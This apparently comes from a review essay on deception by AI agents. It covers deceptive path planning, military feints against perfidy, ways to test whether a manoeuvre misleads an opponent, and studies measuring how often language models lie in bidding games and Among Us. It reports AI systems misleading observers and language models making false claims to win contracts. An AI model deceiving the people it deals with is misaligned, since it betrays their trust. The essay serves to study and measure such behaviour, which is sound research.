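An opponent can be wrong about an agent's destination, its possible actions or its policy. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, designed agents that mislead observers about their destination. In *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2023), the opponent plans without knowing about one of the agent's possible actions, which the agent hides for a while before using. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025), the opponent assumes that the agent is following a certain policy and, because its attention is limited, doesn't notice when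 the agent departs from it.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows most deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. Examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

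Suppose drones feint at the north side of a base, the defenders move their guns north, and a second group kills them from the south. This is a lawful ruse. Now suppose a soldier raises a white flag, the defenders hold their fire, and the soldier shoots them. Both attacks killed the defenders by misleading them, but the second is perfidy because the soldier exploited their duty to spare people who surrender.

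The law draws the line there because perfidy endangers people outside the fight in which it happens. If soldiers often faked surrender, their enemies would stop accepting surrenders and would shoot people who really wanted to give up. A feint, by contrast, only makes enemies more careful about feints. The related rule on the red cross emblem is also mainly meant to protect people, so it forbids misuse of the emblem even if nobody is fooled.

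A feigned withdrawal is a ruse. Retreating troops who haven't surrendered remain lawful targets, so pretending to retreat does not invite the enemy to protect them.

Rewarding an agent only for winning would not discourage it from crossing this line. If a simulated enemy never fired on units that had surrendered, and those units could start fighting again, training could reinforce false surrenders in the same way as feints. But most combat simulators do not include surrender, wounded soldiers or civilians, so an agent could not learn perfidy in them. Perfidy also requires an intention to betray. In a case involving a real autonomous weapon, a court would presumably look for that intention in the people who designed or used it.

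### The satellites' withdrawal

The press accounts of the satellite chase don't describe how the target responded when the hunters turned away, and most of the definitions depend on that:

| Standard | What would decide it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional deception | Whether the target wrongly expected the hunters to keep going, and whether its response helped them | Unknown |
| Systematic false beliefs | Whether the retreat regularly misled the target | Unknown |
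| Intentional deception | Whether the target was misled, and whether the hunters turned away in order to change its response | Unknown |
| Loss to the target | How the target would have fared if it had ignored the retreat | Unknown |
| Belief misalignment | What the target predicted before and after the retreat | Unknown |
| Perfidy | Whether the hunters pretended to have legal protection | No, as far as reported |

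The missing facts could lead to different verdicts. If the target wrongly expected the hunters to leave and still fired its thrusters as before, its beliefs were misaligned, but the hunters gained nothing from the mistake. If it relaxed, and the hunters had turned away only to save fuel, the retreat was functional deception but not intentional deception. Only the verdict on perfidy doesn't depend on what the target believed.

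### The dispute over the word

Critics object that "deception" attributes intentions to a program that only maximises a number. We normally explain a person's deception by what that person wanted and believed, but a combat agent can learn to feint even if nothing in its network represents the opponent's beliefs. Someone who reads that an AI "can use deception", as in the headline about the satellites, may imagine a plan that nobody has shown to exist.

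Park and colleagues accept that it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs, desires or even goals, but argue that people can identify deceptive behaviour without settling the question, because its effects are observable. A defender that moves its guns to the wrong side of a base is equally exposed whether or not the attacking drones intended to mislead it, so the effect matters more to the defender than the drones' inner states.

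Park and colleagues also argue that some AI systems may really have beliefs and goals. According to functionalism, a widely held view in philosophy and cognitive science, a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what the system is made of. Some functionalists would say an agent has a goal if it is disposed to act in ways that would achieve that goal if its beliefs were true. Others also require internal representations with particular properties. Park and colleagues mainly apply the argument to language models, whose varied answers are hard to explain without mentioning goals. The argument is weaker for a small network that steers a drone, because its behaviour is simpler and we may be able to explain a turn just as well by saying that the reward made it more common.

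Another reply uses the causal-game definition, which treats intention as a fact about how a policy would respond to different incentives, so researchers can test for it. Critics can answer that this stretches the word, because the signaller in the war game meets the definition with only one rule for when it is strong and another for when it is weak. Defenders can reply that the definition still usefully separates a retreat that depends on the target's response from one that would have happened anyway.

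The word "deception" also covers both legitimate play and betrayal of trust. Park and colleagues apply it to Pluribus's bluff and Cicero's promise to defend England, both of which the rules of their games allow. But a player who promises to defend another is asking for trust, unlike one who makes a large bet in poker. Meta had also said it trained Cicero to be largely honest. A feint in a simulated dogfight is much closer to the poker bet, since neither pilot has promised anything.

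Defenders of the broad definition can accept this distinction and still call both kinds of behaviour deception, as the law of war does with ruses and perfidy. The objection is stronger when people cite a feint as evidence that an AI system is untrustworthy, because misleading an opponent in a game does not show that an agent would break a promise or lie to its operator.

An agent's intention to deceive is least controversial when its designers reward deception directly. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the agent's reward depends on what the observer believes about the agent's true aim, so training favours changing that belief for its own sake. None of the reported reward terms for the satellite hunters depended on what the target believed. The hunters could still have misled the target intentionally in order to catch it, just as people who deceive usually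 want something other than the false belief itself.

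## How can one test whether a manoeuvre works by misleading?

Researchers can test this by rerunning the same simulated fights and changing only the manoeuvre, the opponent's view of it, or the opponent's forecast of what comes next. This is practical because a simulator can start every fight from the same state. Among the combat studies above, the one in which Gleave and colleagues masked a runner's view of its opponent comes closest, but it changed only what the runner saw.

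### Removing the manoeuvre

Suppose three hunters chase a target, swerve away and then return, as in the satellite chase, and capture it in 70% of runs (all figures here are invented). Researchers rerun the same chases but make the hunters fly straight during the seconds when they would have swerved, then return control to their policies. If the capture rate falls to 45%, the swerve raises it by 25 percentage points against this target.

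Comparing runs in which the hunters happened to swerve with runs in which they didn't would be less reliable. The hunters might swerve mainly when a target is short of propellant, and such targets are easier to catch anyway.

More runs make the estimate of the 25-point difference more precise. Its margin of error is about 13 points with 100 independent runs of each kind and about 1.3 points with 10,000 of each.

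Forcing the hunters to fly straight may also put them in positions they never encountered in training, where they fly badly. Unfamiliarity would then account for some of the 25-point drop. To check, researchers can retrain the hunters with the swerve forbidden. If they get back to 70% without it, the swerve was only one of several good options.

### Hiding the manoeuvre from the target

Next, the hunters swerve as usual, but the simulator shows the target a straight course. If the hunters still capture it in 70% of runs, the gain came from position, because the swerve helped them whether or not the target saw it. If captures fall to 45%, the gain came through the target's reaction. Researchers can also try the reverse, in which the hunters fly straight and the target sees a swerve:

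| Hunters' real course | Course the target sees | Captures if position explains the gain | Captures if the reaction explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve | 70% | 70% |
| Straight | Straight | 45% | 45% |
| Swerve | Straight | 70% | 45% |
| Straight | Swerve | 45% | 70% |

Real results may fall in between. If hiding the swerve gave 55%, the target's reaction would account for 15 of the 25 points and position for the other 10. A result above 70% would mean the reaction had been protecting the target.

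The false picture should last no longer than the swerve. If the target still saw a straight course while the hunters closed in, captures could stay at 70% simply because it had lost track of them. A false picture can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the manoeuvre. For example, masking made Gleave and colleagues' runner worse against normal blockers. Researchers should therefore try a similar distortion in chases without a swerve.

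### Checking what the target expected

A gain that came through the target's reaction doesn't prove that the target had a false belief. It may have expected the hunters to return and turned anyway because every other course was worse. Or its network may have malfunctioned, as the runner's did.

Researchers therefore need to know what the target predicted. Some simulated targets, such as those that use OrbitalGym's filters, already calculate a forecast. Suppose the forecast of the hunters' position one minute ahead is usually wrong by 200 m, but just after a swerve it is wrong by 3 km and puts the hunters too far away. To find out whether this error mattered, researchers can replace the forecast with the hunters' true future course. If captures then drop from 70% to about 45%, the false forecast produced the gain. If they stay at 70%, the forecast was wrong, but correcting it did not help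 the target escape.

Most trained policies turn observations directly into actions and have no separate forecast to inspect. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal signals. They might record the signals inside the target's network during thousands of chases and train the probe to predict whether the hunters will be nearer or farther away a minute later.

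The probe should learn only from chases without the swerve. Otherwise it would learn that hunters who swerve come back, and it would predict their return even if the target was fooled. If the probe then predicts "farther away" after most swerves, the target was probably misled.

A probe can find information that the network carries but doesn't use. Researchers can test for this by altering the signals the probe reads and seeing whether the target's thrust changes. If a probe finds nothing, the network may still hold a prediction in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

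Probing the hunters' networks could show whether they keep track of what the target expects, which bears on whether they intend to mislead it.

### The pirate experiment

Lewis and Miller ran an experiment in which the opponent's beliefs were available at every step. Their agent must deliver something valuable to one of several possible goals, while a pirate tries to reach the right goal first and capture it there. The pirate's intention recogniser compares the agent's path so far with the optimal route to each goal and gives each goal a probability, and its planner steers the pirate towards the most likely goal. The agent and the pirate each take one action per time step, chosen from the same set.

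The researchers compared their deceptive agent with an honest one that goes straight to its goal, and with two versions of an earlier deceptive method. They used 72 combinations of map and goals, with ten random starting placements for each, or 720 trials. On the grid maps, the average capture rates were:

| Agent | Captured by the pirate |
|---|---|
| Lewis and Miller's deceptive agent | 54.0% |
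| Earlier method, given a full model of the map | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
| Earlier method, learning by trial and error | 79.5% |

The honest agent serves the same purpose as the hunters that fly straight. Since the pirate makes its capture at the goal, a detour can help only by changing where the pirate goes, so a better position can't explain the gain. Each agent had about 400 trials on the grid maps, so the 10.5-point gap between the honest agent and the best deceptive one has a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

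Lewis and Miller had expected a larger gain. They found that some detours made the pirate think the real goal less likely without changing which goal it thought most likely, so it kept going the same way. Other detours convinced it that a fake goal was real, but the fake goal lay on the pirate's way to the real one. In both cases the agent misled the pirate, but the only effect was a longer journey for the agent.

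A separate experiment used an observer that only watched. The researchers measured the probability it assigned to the real goal. They also counted the steps the agent had left after the "last deceptive point", from which the observer always considers the real goal most likely. If that point comes at step 40 of a 50-step journey, an opponent has ten steps left to respond.

All three deceptive agents misled the observer more than the honest one did, as measured by the average probability the observer assigned to the real goal, and none was significantly better at it than the others. Yet their capture rates against the pirate ranged from 54.0% to 79.5%. The trial-and-error version of the earlier method took such inefficient routes that the pirate could overtake it even after being fooled. On maps where agents could move in any direction, this version seemed the most deceptive towards the end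 of its journeys, but only because it sometimes failed to reach its goal.

The experiment shows that misleading an opponent can benefit an agent, but the designers built the deception in. The pirate also made no allowance for being deceived.

### How researchers have scored feints

*Feint in Multi-Player Games* (Liu, Jin and Peng, 2024) defines a feint as actions meant to mislead opponents for a strategic advantage. It reports that feints multiplied the reward by 1.90 with one training algorithm and by 2.86 with another. *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, a later version by Liu and Peng, divides a punch into reaching out, making contact and pulling back. A feint uses part of that sequence and then returns smoothly to a resting position, from which the boxer throws a real punch.

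Their score for a feint has two parts. The first adds up rewards over time, giving low weights to the feint itself and high weights to the punch that follows, with a separate term for later effects. The second increases as the feint leads the players into situations and actions that would otherwise be rare, but neither part measures what the opponent expects.

Liu and Peng tested feints in a simulated boxing game with two players and with six, using four training algorithms. Without feints, the players usually earned similar rewards. When the researchers let one player feint, it earned clearly more than its opponents, and in the six-player game it also earned more than its own teammates, who couldn't feint. These were the game's ordinary rewards, so the scoring formula did not inflate them.

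But the feinting player could also look ahead, which the other players could not. Before using a feint, it simulated the feint and the following punch, and went ahead only if they scored better than its normal play. This look-ahead could account for some or all of the gain. A fairer comparison would give a second player the same look-ahead with ordinary punches only. The researchers also measured rewards, variety of play and computing time, but not how often an opponent guarded the wrong place.

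In another test, based on AlphaStar, the researchers report that feints roughly halved exploitability, from about 0.097 to 0.049. They calculated exploitability with their own formula, which also rewards unusual play, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the players became harder to beat. The researchers added the feints themselves, so the result isn't evidence that AlphaStar learned to feint.

Liu and Peng's account of timing suggests a better test. They illustrate three cases with example fights. If a feint is too short, the real punch arrives while the opponent is still defending. If it is too long, the opponent hits first. Between the two, the feint succeeds. If a feint works through the opponent's response, it should therefore succeed most often at some intermediate length, and this length should increase when researchers slow the opponent's reactions. If the gain comes from position,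 the best length is less likely to depend on the opponent's reaction time. *FootsiesGym* already lets researchers change the reaction delay.

### Retrained opponents and equilibrium play

Researchers can also stop training the hunters and continue training the target against them. If captures fall from 70% to 45%, the swerve depended on a weakness that the target could correct. The target may have learned to expect the hunters to return, or to avoid the places where the swerve gave them a better position. Repeating the hidden-swerve test on the retrained target would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

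If captures stay at 70% after the target is retrained, the hunters may still be misleading it. In the bluffing game, even a defender at equilibrium sometimes yields to a weak attacker, and more training can't prevent this. The extra training may also have been too short or too narrow for the target to find the right response. Retraining is therefore a better test of how durable a trick is than of how it works.

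Where researchers can calculate an equilibrium, they can compare an agent's actions with it step by step. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for a simple football game on a grid. When the path to the goal in the east is clear, an attacker following a smoothed version of the equilibrium strategy moves east with a probability of about 0.96. The researchers also made a timid attacker that, in the same situation, moves east with a probability of only about 0.1 and is more likely to wait or move west. A move other than east is therefore about 22 times as likely from the timid attacker (0.9 against 0.04), so a few moves are enough to tell the two apart.

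The timid attacker's retreats might look like lures, but the researchers had made it reluctant to advance, so a departure from equilibrium is not necessarily deceptive. Equilibrium play can also include deception. *Feints*, by Hendricks and McAfee, studies a game in which one player attacks, the other defends, and a signal reveals something about the attacker's plans. In equilibrium, the attacker always puts more resources into the attack than into misdirection if the signal reveals little, and feints only some of the time if it reveals a lot. An agent that seldom feints may therefore be feinting at the equilibrium rate.

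### Expert opinion and striking episodes

Experts can recognise manoeuvres that a researcher would miss, but they tend to infer understanding from how something moves. *VirtualFencer* (2025) describes a simulated fencer built from strategies in videos of real bouts. Professionals who fenced against it wrote that it "understands right of way", the rule that decides who scores when both fencers hit. One took its short, careful steps as a sign that it understood how to pace a long attack. That description of the steps may be accurate, but a system can reproduce good footwork from videos without understanding why fencers use it.

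A blind test would make expert opinions more useful. Researchers could show experts recordings of the swerve, some from runs in which the target saw it and others in which the simulator hid it from the target. If the experts rated both kinds equally deceptive, they were judging the shape of the movement, not its effect on the target.

Recordings chosen for display may also be atypical. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), about a program that plays the strategy game Generals.io, says that the program's feints and sidesteps include movements that even the top players don't make, and cites four replays as examples. Four replays can't show how often the program makes such movements or how often they fail.

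Hand-picked examples are weak evidence that a manoeuvre works by misleading, because chance can produce them. If an aimless wobble happened to look like a feint that fooled the opponent once in every thousand fights, there would be about ten examples in the 10,000 fights that Gavin and colleagues ran for each pairing of drones. Choosing only fights that the agent won would also make the feint seem to succeed every time.

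The remedy is to define the manoeuvre before looking for it, then count every case. *Fig* (2026) automates part of this. A language model writes variants of a game, along with a program that classifies a behaviour as present, absent or a near-miss. In a near-miss, the record closely matches the behaviour, but the defining event doesn't happen. A second judgement, based on a rubric, supplements the program's classification.

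For the satellite chase, the rule might count a lure if the hunters turn away, the target cuts its thrust within 20 seconds, and the hunters turn back. If the hunters turn away but the target keeps thrusting, the chase counts as a near-miss, and the number of near-misses shows how often the manoeuvre fails to draw a response. Researchers should also apply the rule to agents from new training runs, since different runs often produce different behaviour. The count wouldn't prove deception, because the target might cut its thrust for another reason, but it would give researchers a fair sample of chases to rerun with the swerve removed or hidden.

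### Why counts of false statements don't carry over to movement

Researchers who study language models can measure deception more directly, because a statement can be false. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language models compete for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs and abilities. An auditor, the model GPT-4o, compared the bidder's statements with the profile. If a developer who needed 21 days promised to finish in 14, for example, the auditor should count a false claim. The paper uses three measures:

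- Deception rate is the share of sessions in which the bidder makes at least one false claim.
- Deception intensity is the average number of false claims per session.
- Deception density is the share of the bidder's turns that contain a false claim.

If a bidder is honest in one five-turn session and makes three false claims over two turns of another, its rate is 50%, its intensity 1.5 and its density 20%.

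Two people checked 50 sessions, and their judgements of which turns were deceptive agreed closely with the auditor's (kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The paper's results are harder to trust. When it had permission to deceive, the model Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and its density from 70% to 82% after one round of reflecting on a session and rewriting its own instructions.

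The starting figures came from single-message bids, for which rate and density should be equal by definition, yet the paper gives a rate of 94% and a density of 70%. The bidder in the other seat won only 2% of these sessions, although the client had to choose one of the two, and Ying and colleagues don't explain the missing wins. In a smaller test, Gemini-2.5-Pro won every session after being told not to lie, with a density of only about 40%, so winning did not require more frequent lying.

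Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us played by copies of the language model Llama 3.2. In the game, a few impostors secretly kill the other players, and the survivors meet to discuss whom to vote out. Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive remarks into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (being misleadingly vague). On a sample of 50 remarks, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

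Equivocation made up 91.2% of the remarks coded as deceptive, and falsification 2.2%. Games with more votes to eject a player had more equivocation, perhaps partly because they also had more meetings. None of the three kinds of deceptive remark reliably predicted who won. Equivocation was also the most common category for crewmates, who had no killings to hide, so the remarks coded as deceptive may have included vague speech as well as attempts to mislead.

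These measures don't transfer directly to movement because a movement isn't a statement that can be checked against the facts. An aircraft's roll to the left can mislead only if the opponent expects it to be followed by something that doesn't happen, so researchers need the opponent's forecast as well as a record of the flight. Ying and colleagues' auditor, by contrast, counts a lie whether or not the client believes it.

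A density would also depend on how researchers divided up the flight, because continuous flight lacks the natural turns of conversation. If a drone feints for one second of a ten-second chase, 10% of its actions belong to the feint. If an analyst instead divides the chase into four manoeuvres, one of which is the feint, the density is 25%. Milkowski and Weninger left out nonverbal cues, so their categories were never meant for movement.

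An aircraft can also send signals with a fixed meaning, such as a radio message or an identification code. If a drone transmits the code of a friendly aircraft, an auditor can check it against the simulator's record and mark it false, just as with a bid. For a swerve, the nearest equivalent to a deception rate is the share of swerves that leave the opponent's forecast less accurate than it would have been without the swerve.
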